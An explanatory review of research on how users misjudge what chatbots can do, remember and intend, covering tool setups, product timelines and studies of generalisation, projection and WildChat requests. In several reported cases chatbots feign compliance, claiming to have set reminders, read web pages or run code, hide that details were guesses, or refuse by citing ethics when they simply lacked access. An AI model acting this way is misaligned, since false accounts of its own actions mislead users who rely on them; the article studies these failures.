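# How users come to overestimate what chatbots can do, remember and intend

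## What a chatbot can do depends on how it is set up

A chatbot is a computer program that people write or speak to in ordinary language. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that companies train to continue text. Their replies read much like a person's, and users come to believe that the chatbot looked a fact up, will do something later, remembers last week's conversation or meant something by its words. Whether such a belief is true can vary from one chatbot to another, and users often can't tell from the reply alone.

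*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks a chatbot for a reminder at nine the next morning. The chatbot replies, "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am," and the user closes the window without setting an alarm. This chatbot has no scheduler, and its software will not run again until the user writes another message, so no reminder comes. A product with a scheduler could have given exactly the same reply.

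### From message to reply

The difference lies outside the *model*, which is the trained network that produces text. The *assistant* is the deployed system a user talks to, which combines the model with instructions, tools, memory and an interface. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) traces several popular errors about chatbots to confusing the two.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a reminder to pay the rent. The product's software first assembles a long piece of text. It usually begins with instructions from the company or developer, which the user normally doesn't see. It also includes descriptions of any tools the model may call, the conversation so far, the new message, and whatever the software has retrieved from files or stored notes. All of this has to fit into the *context window*, the text the model can take into account when it writes a reply.

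Engineers measure the context window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In August 2025 one of the models in ChatGPT had a limit of 196,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Long conversations can reach such limits, so since November 2025 Claude's software has summarised earlier messages when a chat gets close to the limit, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The model may therefore be working from a summary of what the user wrote earlier in the same conversation.

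The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout, so the model does not learn from a conversation the way a colleague would. Anything that carries over to a later conversation has to be stored outside the model.

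The model's output can be ordinary text, which goes to the screen, or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details: create a reminder, tomorrow, 9 am, "pay rent". The call is only text, so other software has to read it and do the work, such as adding an entry to a reminder list, querying a search engine or running a program. The result goes back into the context window, and the model runs again to make another call or write the reply. Lin points out that this loop can control quite elaborate behaviour, although every step is still next-token prediction.

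A *turn*, as Tang and colleagues define it, is everything that happens between the user's message and the moment control returns to the user. It ends when the model produces a message with no tool call. In a plain chat product, nothing runs after that. But if a tool call has added an entry to a scheduler, the scheduler will start the software again at the scheduled time.

The sentence "I'll remind you" and the call that creates the reminder are separate pieces of output, and either can occur without the other. The model may also lack the information it needs to make the promise accurately. Developers give it descriptions of its tools but, according to Tang and colleagues, almost never state whether the system will run again after the turn. Tang and colleagues call a promise an "empty commitment" when nothing in the setup could carry it out.

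Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin an answer while it is still using tools and add findings later without another prompt. A user who reads only the first part may see text written before the search results arrived.

### The same model behind different text boxes

Tang and colleagues ran the same models on the same requests in five setups. The first had no tools. The second had a few tools whose effects end with the turn, such as a clock, a calculator and a document search. The other three each added one tool with lasting effects to the second setup: a scheduler, a memory store, or a way to pass tickets to human staff. A chatbot could fully carry out a request for a reminder only with the scheduler. "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time" required the memory store, and a request for a call back from a person required the ticket tool. None of the setups could send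 email, so no model, however capable, could keep a promise to email a summary.

Something close to this experiment happened in public by accident. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied logs from WildChat, a free website that collected more than a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. The site used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Its public source code shows that it sent the model only the message history and a few settings. Users could not get web access, upload files or run code through the site. They had no accounts, so nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

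During much of the same period, paying users of OpenAI's own site could choose GPT-4 with web browsing or with a tool for running programs. If a user pasted a link into ChatGPT with browsing switched on, the software could fetch the page. Given the same link on WildChat, the chatbot could only produce text about what such a page might contain.

What a single product can do may also change over time. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's paying subscribers web browsing in May 2023, switched it off on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of web pages on request, and began restoring it on 27 September. A subscriber who learned in June that ChatGPT could open web pages would have been wrong to assume it still could in August, though the feature was back by the end of October.

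What a chatbot can do on a given day also varies from user to user. When OpenAI launched scheduled reminders in January 2025, some subscribers could set them at once. Free users who asked for one were told to try Siri, Google or Alexa instead, as Axios' *ChatGPT can remind you to do stuff now* (2025) reported. That reply was accurate for free users but would have been wrong for a subscriber who had the feature.

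### When assistants gained their tools

ChatGPT gained browsing and code first, memory about a year later, and scheduling in 2025. Most of the dates in the table come from the companies' release notes. SamMobile (2025) described Gemini's scheduled actions in June 2025, and Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in November's Gemini Drop* (2025) introduced Gemini's agent, an assistant that works through several steps on its own.

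| Date | Assistant | New ability | Who had it at that point | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | Web browsing | Plus subscribers (beta) | OpenAI |
| July 2023 | ChatGPT | Running code | Plus subscribers (beta) | OpenAI |
| February to April 2024 | ChatGPT | Cross-session memory | A test group, then Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea | OpenAI |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT | Scheduled tasks | Plus, Pro and Team subscribers (beta) | OpenAI |
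| June 2025 | Gemini | Scheduled actions | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers | SamMobile |
| August 2025 | Claude | Reading, clicking and navigating in the Chrome browser | Users of an experimental extension | Anthropic |
| September to October 2025 | Claude | Cross-session memory | Team and Enterprise, then Max and Pro subscribers | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Gemini | Agent for multi-step tasks | Users of an experimental feature | Google |
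| November 2025 | Claude | Scheduled tasks in the browser | Max subscribers (beta) | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Claude | Operating the user's own computer | Pro and Max subscribers (research preview) | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT | Tasks on websites that require a login | Plus and Pro subscribers | OpenAI |

What a chatbot can do depends partly on the user's plan. ChatGPT's free users got scheduled tasks in August 2026, nineteen months after paying subscribers. Claude's memory reached free accounts in March 2026, about half a year after the first business customers got it. During those months, a person could describe their assistant accurately and still mislead a friend who had a cheaper account.

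As of late 2026, the most expensive plans include assistants that keep working while the user is away. OpenAI calls its assistants dots, and each has its own computer in the cloud. Since late October, some American subscribers have been able to get unprompted text messages from their dots. In November OpenAI added a wallet that lets a dot pay for a purchase once the user has approved the merchant, the items and the total. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), approval alone does not confirm an order.

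Some chatbot products can now work between messages, though it was once fair to assume that chatbots did not. Anthropic is bringing Cowork, its agent for office work, into ordinary Claude conversations, and Cowork's scheduled tasks can run even when none of the user's devices are online. Google's similar product, Gemini Spark, starts work at a set time, when a particular kind of email arrives, or when news breaks on a chosen topic.

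Whether ChatGPT can deliver the nine o'clock reminder still depends on the user's plan and the mode they are using. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of three active tasks for free accounts and fifteen for Pro. Free tasks run in loose windows such as "morning", so a reminder at exactly nine requires a paid plan. Scheduled tasks do not support voice chats or custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users have tailored to a purpose), so a user can schedule a reminder in one mode but not in another on the same subscription.

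Gemini offers scheduled actions in its ordinary chats and, separately, schedules in Spark. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, the Spark schedules are not available to users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Nigeria or the European Economic Area, or to anyone signed in with a work or school account. Spark also skips a scheduled task if the user has reached a usage limit or already has fifteen tasks in progress. If the user travels to another time zone, a message scheduled for nine o'clock still arrives at nine o'clock in their home time zone.

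Assistants with tools can act on the outside world, sometimes in ways nobody asked for. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled action from completing an unintended task. In a milder case, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may set up a weekly finance update that the user never requested.

### Overestimation, trust and reliance

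Beliefs about "chatbots" therefore can't be sorted into true and false ones. O'Brien and colleagues define a misconception relative to the tool being used, as believing that it has an ability it lacks or missing one of its important properties. Their example is the code-running tool in ChatGPT, which OpenAI first offered to subscribers as an option and later made a default. Whether a user was wrong to expect it depended on the product, the date and the subscription.

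A user *overestimates* an assistant when they wrongly believe that the particular system they are using can do, has done, remembers or intends something.

Users can also underestimate what a chatbot can do. In Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, the reporter admitted to never having thought of asking ChatGPT to do something in the future, although it already could. Outdated advice can have the same effect. "It can't look things up" was sound guidance for most ChatGPT users in early 2023, but anyone who still follows it is underestimating the product.

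A mistaken belief does no harm until someone acts on it, and researchers distinguish the attitude from the behaviour. *Trust* is the attitude that a system will do what is needed, while *reliance* is following the system's output or leaving a task to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines *overreliance* as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong output or by delegating a decision inappropriately. The opposite, underreliance, is ignoring good advice or avoiding a system that would have helped.

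In the reminder case, the user believes that a reminder exists, trusts the assistant to deliver it, and relies on it by not setting an alarm. Belief, trust and reliance can also occur separately. A cautious user might believe in the reminder but set an alarm anyway, and so hold a false belief without relying on it. A programmer short of time may accept generated code while doubting it. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, but they also note that the link between trust and reliance is not linear, since people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. If someone skips the check because they are in a hurry, understanding the assistant better may not change what they do.

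Users can know which tools a chatbot used and still trust its answer too much. For example, a user may correctly believe that the assistant searched the web but accept a wrong answer that the model wrote from the results.

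## How people infer abilities from conversation

A pocket calculator's keys show what it can do, but a chatbot's empty text box doesn't. Users can type anything into it, such as a sum, a request for a poem or an order to cancel a subscription, and nothing in the box marks the requests that this particular chatbot can't carry out. Users therefore have to work out its abilities some other way, often from the conversation itself.

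In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) start from an older theory of how people use computers, which describes two difficulties: getting the machine to do something and understanding what it did. A chatbot makes the first much easier because users can state what they want. But before typing, they have to imagine what the system could do with the request, a problem the researchers call the *capability gap*. Ordinary software spares users most of that effort because each button corresponds to a function. ChatGPT's start page offered some example prompts in 2023, but the researchers found them too general to plan a task with.

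This theory is supported by an analysis of interfaces, with no user experiment, so it explains why people have to guess but doesn't show how often they guess wrong. The term has also shifted a little, as Subramonyam and Seifert (2025), in *Envisioning*, use "capability gap" to mean not knowing what to expect in the output. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), still treats the wider problem as unsolved.

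### From one answer to the next

One way people judge a chatbot's abilities is by generalising from answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Their *human generalization function* describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

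In their notation, f is the model, x is the question the person is wondering about, and x′ is the question whose answer they have seen. The person's initial belief that f will get x right is b(x | f), a number between 0 and 1. After they see the answer to x′, it becomes b(x | x′, f). The change is

Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Someone who watches a model solve a university physics problem may become more confident that it can do elementary maths, but their confidence in its knowledge of Japanese literature may not change.

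To measure Δ, Vafa and colleagues asked paid online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and asked again. They did not name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most estimates did not change. The main survey therefore favoured question pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, so its participants changed their estimates more than they would have with random pairs.

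The changes in belief were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the responses, scored 0.81 at distinguishing the pairs of questions that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Mistakes also seemed to matter more than successes. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

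People's generalisations could be reasonable and still turn out wrong. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, correctly tracked which positions players held in a football puzzle. Participants who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

### How a better model can do worse in use

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which questions to give a model. Let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(x | f) be the share of the user's questions to f that are x. The model's performance in use is then

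Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

On a fixed set of questions, a model that gets everything right that another model does, and more, can't score lower. But people may ask a more capable model harder questions, so it could score lower in use.

Suppose a bookkeeper has 60 arithmetic questions and 40 tax questions, and can use two models, A and B. She gives a model a type of question only if she is at least 80% confident in it for that type. She trusts both models with arithmetic but starts out 50% confident in each on tax. She then tries each on one extra tax question, which A gets wrong and B gets right.

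| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions it can answer | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Tax questions it can answer | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Her confidence about tax after the trial | 20% | 90% |
| Questions she hands over | 60 | 100 |
| Right answers | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 20 |
| Share right | 100% | 80% |

Suppose model B can answer every question that model A can. A smaller share of the answers it gives a bookkeeper are still right, because one success persuaded her to trust it with all her tax questions. Model B gives her 20 more right answers than model A and 20 more wrong ones, so she is worse off using it if a wrong answer hurts her more than a right one helps.

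Vafa and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible and looked for one among eight real models. Their score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong, and it can give extra weight to the wrong ones. With equal weights, which suit a user who needs only 50% confidence, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. With weights for a user who demands 99% confidence, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379.

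That is a small difference, and GPT-4 was still first at a 90% threshold. The study also used BERT to estimate people's beliefs instead of asking people who had tried each model. The result is better evidence that people are overconfident about all eight models than that GPT-4 is especially misleading. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures imply that people were, on average, about 60% confident in those answers, whichever model gave them.

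### Judging difficulty by human standards

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI's success on one question to carry over to another because they judge AI much as they judge each other. If a student solves a hard problem, we assume she can solve easier ones, and if she fails an easy problem, we doubt her ability in general. These inferences work for AI only if the problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI.

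Dreyfuss and Raux call the habit *human projection* and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI.

When λ is 0, people judge AI by its own record, and when λ is 1, they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly in August 2023, and how hard a problem was for people barely helped predict whether it would miss it. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance, while another 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do.

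On average, people's predictions of ChatGPT's success rate were about right, at 80%, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. They expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, when it solved around 80% of both.

The study also estimated that seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised participants' confidence in its answer to another hard problem by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Difficulty had a smaller effect when ChatGPT failed, and failing an easy problem lowered confidence by about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

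A second experiment tested whether practice would correct this. Over 60 rounds, 117 people chose a human or an AI to solve each problem and learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved more of the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI solved more of the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and other human-like features, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box".

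The earlier *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This seems hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' pilot, in which many pairs of questions changed no one's beliefs. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise within a field they see as one ability, for example from maths to physics but not to literature.

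*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory study, found that participants projected both general human traits and their own individual traits onto generative AI, and that these were separate tendencies.

### Newer tests and underestimation

All these experiments used models that newer ones now outperform. ChatGPT 3.5 did about equally well on easy and hard maths problems, but Dreyfuss and Raux offer this only as an example, and it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 perform. If people still expected a model to solve 65% of the hardest problems when it solved nearly all of them, projection would mostly lead them to *underestimate* it.

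The closest recent test had mixed results. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

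Average bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could explain. However, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did.

This doesn't refute projection, because the design set two of projection's effects against each other. Participants who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. If people judge AI as they judge students, the failures should lower their opinion of it and the successes should raise it. In the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring tests that fits Dreyfuss and Raux's assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly because only the total number of right answers matters.

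Other 2026 studies suggest that people's stated beliefs about AI often don't respond to experience at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials with 240 participants and found that reported beliefs often didn't change, though this may partly be because people rounded their answers or moved a slider coarsely. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants revised their view on the next task in 10.7% of cases after an apparently obvious AI mistake, compared with 22% of other cases. They may have stopped listening to the AI, but the participants who saw such mistakes also tended to update little in general, and the pattern was less clear once the analysis allowed for that.

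The clearest evidence of underestimation in actual use comes from Dreyfuss and Raux's field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some misunderstood the question in ways a person might. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install one but would be unlikely to recommend baby food.

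The strange mistakes put more parents off the chatbot, Dewey. After seeing them, 39% of parents chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the natural mistakes, and 1.3% went on to use it, compared with 3.3%. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so many of those who left were probably turning down good advice because of errors that a person wouldn't make.

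*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes what the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call *anthropocentric bias*, the error of dismissing an ability because the system doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. A single failure may come from the wording of the request or a limit on the length of the answer rather than a lack of ability. Lin argues that people who think of chatbots as "just autocomplete" tend to overlook what a model can do once it has tools.

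### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, but didn't think it was more capable.

In one of their studies, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to submitting its text unchanged. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.05-point drop in intended use on the five-point scale. A typical difference between students, about 3.6 questions, therefore corresponded to less than a fifth of a point. The relationship was stronger in a representative sample of 1,006 American adults, who said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for jobs such as creating a recipe or training new employees. In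 that sample, a typical difference in knowledge (4.6 questions) corresponded to almost half a point on a seven-point scale.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. In a survey of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more likely to agree that AI "seems magical" and to feel awe at it, but they also feared it more and rated it as *less* capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article. When a task didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour, the more knowledgeable people were instead keener to use AI.

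The studies measured knowledge without trying to change it, so they can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less willing to use it. They also don't show that people who know less about AI overestimate it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that marketing AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate it. That may be true, but people can be impressed by a chatbot and eager to use it without thinking it is very capable.

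### What "sure" implies

The experiments on generalisation and projection mostly used questions with right answers. When a user asks a chatbot to do something, such as set a reminder, the reply is often all they can check at first.

If you ask a colleague to send you a file tonight and she replies "Sure", you assume that she has access to it, even though she hasn't said so, because a cooperative person without access would have told you. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as cooperative in this way, with listeners assuming that speakers are trying to be truthful, relevant and suitably informative, and filling in what they leave unsaid. Similarly, someone who makes a promise normally implies that she can keep it.

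People often carry social habits over to computers, and a chatbot that writes like a colleague encourages them to assume it can do what it offers to do. But that assumption depends on the speaker knowing what she can do, and a model that promises a reminder often lacks information about whether it can send one. Subramonyam and colleagues point out that Grice's principles of conversation also require each side to keep track of what the other knows and thinks, which is hard for people to do with a language model.

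The experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people generalise from one test question to another. They didn't measure how strongly users infer an ability from a chatbot's "Sure". The same reasoning would apply to refusals. A user who once read "I can't set reminders" has good reason not to ask again, and may keep setting alarms by hand long after the assistant gains the feature.

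## Requests for actions the assistant cannot perform

A request often takes for granted an ability, called a *presupposed capability*, that the assistant may or may not have. For example, someone who pastes a link into a chatbot and writes "look at this website" seems to assume that it can open web pages. Researchers can't tell from most chat logs whether the assumption was wrong, because the logs don't record which tools were switched on.

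O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using logs from WildChat, whose chatbot had no tools and no memory of earlier conversations, so any request that relied on either was a mismatch. The logs also come from ordinary use. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access in exchange for permission to collect their conversations, and nobody told the users what to ask.

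### Finding the mismatches

The researchers kept only English conversations containing code in Python, which they could all read. That left 11,429 conversations, too many to read given how few misconceptions they were likely to contain. In an earlier random sample of 500, only 50 had contained anything that looked like a misconception.

Language models did the first sorting. One model checked every conversation against eight types of misconception, with instructions to flag even doubtful cases. A stronger model reviewed its 2,080 flags and kept about half, and a third model judged those against written definitions. At least one researcher then read each remaining conversation and accepted or overruled the model's labels. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the researchers had 754 conversations, of which 450 contained at least one request for something the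 chatbot couldn't do.

O'Brien and her co-authors started with eleven types and kept the eight that people could recognise with some confidence, dropping those that depended too much on guessing what the user meant. For example, a user who asks "will this one work or no?" about a program may think the chatbot can run it, or may just want an opinion on the code. Even with the clearer types, three annotators who labelled 30 conversations reached an agreement score of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.72 after they discussed their differences and tightened the rules.

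The 450 conversations are about 4% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. The second model discarded half of the flags, and nobody checked the ones it discarded. The earlier random sample, which used looser definitions, had produced 10%. Neither figure can be generalized to all chatbot users, because WildChat ran on a website for software developers and this study kept only the conversations with Python in them.

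### What people asked for

| Type of request | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | "look at this website" | 221 |
| Algebra and arithmetic | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 |
| Running code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| Images, sound or other non-text output | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 |
| Memory of an earlier conversation | "do you remember our last convo?" | 8 |
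| Access to the user's own computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| Knowledge newer than the model's training | "update to the latest versions" | 6 |
| A command to clear the conversation | "clear" | 5 |

The counts add up to more than 450 because some conversations contained several types of request.

Nearly half of the conversations involved the internet. Users often linked to background reading, such as documentation for the chatbot to consult before checking their code. Others wanted a program to collect data from a particular page, which requires knowing how the page is laid out. The model couldn't see the page, so it typically made up the names of the page's elements.

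Sometimes the guess was right. When a user linked to a well-known dataset about Titanic passengers, the model's code used the correct column names, presumably because the dataset appears often in training data. Another user linked to a more obscure weather dataset and got code that referred to nonexistent columns. When the user reported the error, the chatbot told them to check that they had loaded the data properly, without mentioning that the column names were guesses.

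The algebra category is weaker evidence of a false belief. A user who types "7.64*22.4" needs the right answer and may not care whether a calculator produced it, and language models can often do simple sums without one. The method matters more for harder problems. One user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389, and the chatbot replied with a program and what looked like its output, which listed two combinations. One contained a 6 and the other a 14, but neither number was among the user's eleven. A chatbot told another user, who was apparently doing homework, that the Earth's effective temperature is about 0.6 kelvin. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin, but the user went on to the next problem.

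The categories with few conversations are too small to compare, and some of these requests may be more common among other users. One of the seven users who asked for access to their own computer wanted a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one. Tang and colleagues also looked for requests in WildChat for their benchmark of promises about later action, but none passed their review.

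### A request is not proof of a belief

O'Brien and colleagues call what they found *potential* misconceptions because people can ask for something without expecting to get it, perhaps to test the chatbot or just in case it works. In one conversation, the user asked for random numbers to decide a rook's moves in a chess-like game, and the chatbot said that a random function had returned a 3. A few messages later, the user asked whether it had really called a function or had "just made them up", and the chatbot replied that the numbers were hypothetical.

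Homework is another complication, since at least 27% of the conversations about images and other non-text output looked like pasted assignments. If an assignment ends with an instruction to attach a screenshot, a student who pastes it all into the chat has technically asked for an image, perhaps without reading that line.

A more direct approach is to ask users what they were thinking. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people talk to one of 20 models about tasks of their own choosing and privately note why they sent a message or how they felt about a reply. Their notes differed substantially from their messages, and even leading models had trouble inferring them from the conversation. A person or model inferring users' beliefs from a chat log can therefore misjudge them. The labels may still be right, since a user who keeps insisting that a chatbot open a link leaves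 less doubt about what they believe than one who asks once.

### Five kinds of reply

The chatbot's replies to these requests fell into five groups, and one conversation could contain several.

- **Refusal.** A user asked whether the chatbot had called a function to make it run, and it answered, "I cannot run the code myself".
- **An answer with a caveat.** The chatbot wrote a program to collect data from a website it couldn't see, and added that some details would depend on how the site was built.
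- **A substitute.** A user asked for a picture of a curve and got a Python script that would draw one. "no, I mean, directly draw a plot in this chat window", the user replied.
- **Fabricated compliance.** The chatbot claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and reported what it had supposedly found there.
- **An attempt that didn't mention the limitation.** The chatbot gave the result of a sum or a short program, right or wrong, without explaining how it had got there.

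A refusal gives the user the most information about what the chatbot can do, but that information is not always accurate. In one case the model refused to collect data from a website on the grounds that doing so was "unethical" and against OpenAI's policies, when it actually could not, because it had no internet access. Fabricated compliance is the most misleading response, though some users noticed it. One user linked to an article about combining forecasting models, got a summary of something else, and replied "what are you talking about?" along with the article's title.

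The researchers counted only refusals, by searching the chatbot's messages for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access". They found at least one in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The other 69% include caveats, substitutes and correct answers as well as fabrications. The search covered whole conversations, so it may also have counted refusals of other requests.

Refusals appeared in 62.9% of the conversations about images and other non-text output but in only 25.3% of those about the internet. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because a chatbot limited to text can easily write a plausible summary of a page it hasn't read, but can't fake a picture. The chatbot did occasionally invent something in place of a picture, such as a link to a screenshot.

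The way they labelled conversations may have widened the gap. If a user asked for a plot and was happy with code that would draw it, they assumed the user had wanted code all along and left the conversation out of the image group, which raised that group's refusal rate. But they applied the same rule to algebra, where the refusal rate was only 25.9%, so the rule can't fully explain the gap.

### Who asked again

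WildChat's logs contain a scrambled version of each user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The researchers treated each address as one person and checked who had made the same type of request in more than one conversation.

| Type of request | Conversations with a refusal | Addresses that made the request again |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
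| Algebra and arithmetic | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Running code | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Images and other non-text output | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

The 26 addresses with repeat requests for internet access accounted for nearly half of all the conversations about it. The 18% figure is also an underestimate, because the researchers had already removed near-identical repeats, and almost all of the labelled repeats were requests for internet access.

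One reading is that users learn from failures they can see. Someone who asks for a picture and doesn't get one learns that the chatbot can't draw. But if a user pastes a link and gets a believable summary, they may go on pasting links in the false belief that the chatbot can open them, because it appears to have done what they asked.

But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the users who didn't get their picture may have left. They would then disappear from the logs regardless of what they had learned, while those who got a convincing fake had more reason to come back. The logs aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

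There are other reasons for caution. Programmers often have links to paste, but a person may want a picture of a three-headed horse only once. The difference between the types of request remained after the researchers adjusted for how many conversations each address had, but that adjustment doesn't account for how often people needed each thing. The middle of the table doesn't fit the pattern well either, because refusals were more common for running code than for algebra, yet users repeated the two requests about equally often. Finding no repeats among only 62 addresses is also compatible with a true repeat rate of up to about 6%.

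Users sometimes repeat a request after the chatbot refuses it, even within a single conversation. One user asked five times for graphs of stock prices, although the chatbot had replied that it couldn't create images. In the fifth request, the user suggested a workaround: "You can make screenshots from Python results".

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that IP addresses are also a poor way to identify people. Several people can share an address, and one person can have several. They followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom they could identify more reliably, and found that individuals changed their habits very little over six months of 2024. Heavy users differed from light users almost from the start. Some of the people who kept pasting links into WildChat may therefore have been doing what they always did, regardless of the replies. The Copilot study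 measured broad habits, such as the kinds of task people brought, so it can't show whether users had learned what the chatbot could do.

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 American undergraduates, sent between December 2022 and January 2024. Students tended to use ChatGPT less the following week when it had told them it couldn't do something, which fits the idea that refusals drive people away. However, students who met more of these refusals also used ChatGPT for longer before giving it up. That may only be because frequent users have more chances to be refused, and 36 students are too few to show whether this is the reason.

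One student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book. When ChatGPT replied that it couldn't see images, the student wrote "dumbass" and left. Another student asked it to answer a job interview question, and ChatGPT replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how they could answer it themselves and got a usable outline.

If users learn mainly from failures they can see, what they learn depends on how often they see one. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to look for failures of any kind in 100,000 WildChat conversations. They found failures in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. That 79% would include users who noticed the problem and closed the window. In conversations where the user wrote more than one message, the share of failures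 without a visible reaction was 50%.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' messages to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These models failed much less often, which is good evidence that newer models make fewer mistakes. Most of their failures were again invisible, but each conversation ended with the model's reply, so no user had a chance to object. The test is therefore poor evidence of how many of the remaining mistakes people would notice.

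### What users expect of assistants that have tools

WildChat's models are old, and many of the requests would be reasonable today because many assistants can now open links and run code. Studies of such assistants are small, and most rely on interviews or watching people work, so they can show what kinds of misunderstanding occur but not how common they are.

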